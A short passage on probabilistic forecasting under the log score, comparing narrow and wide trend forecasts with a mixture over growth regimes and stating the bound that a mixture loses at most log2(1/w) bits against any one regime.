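The narrow trend scores one bit better than the mixture if the trend holds and 24 bits worse if the fast regime happens. But the wide trend scores much better than the mixture when growth falls between the regimes, at 16 or 512 times. A forecaster who isn't confident about the exact rates should therefore widen each regime until the gaps fill in. If the resulting distribution has one broad peak, a single trend with error bars that reflect the uncertainty will do nearly as well and is simpler to explain.

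Under the log score, a mixture also can't score worse than regime $k$ alone by more than $\log_2(1/w_k)$ bits, because the sum is never smaller than any one of its terms. If the current trend turns out to be right, a forecaster who gave it a weight of 50% loses at most one bit compared with forecasting from the trend alone, and one who gave it 80% loses at most a third of a bit. If the forecaster updates the weights by the likelihood rule after every outcome, the same limit applies to the total loss over any number of forecasts.
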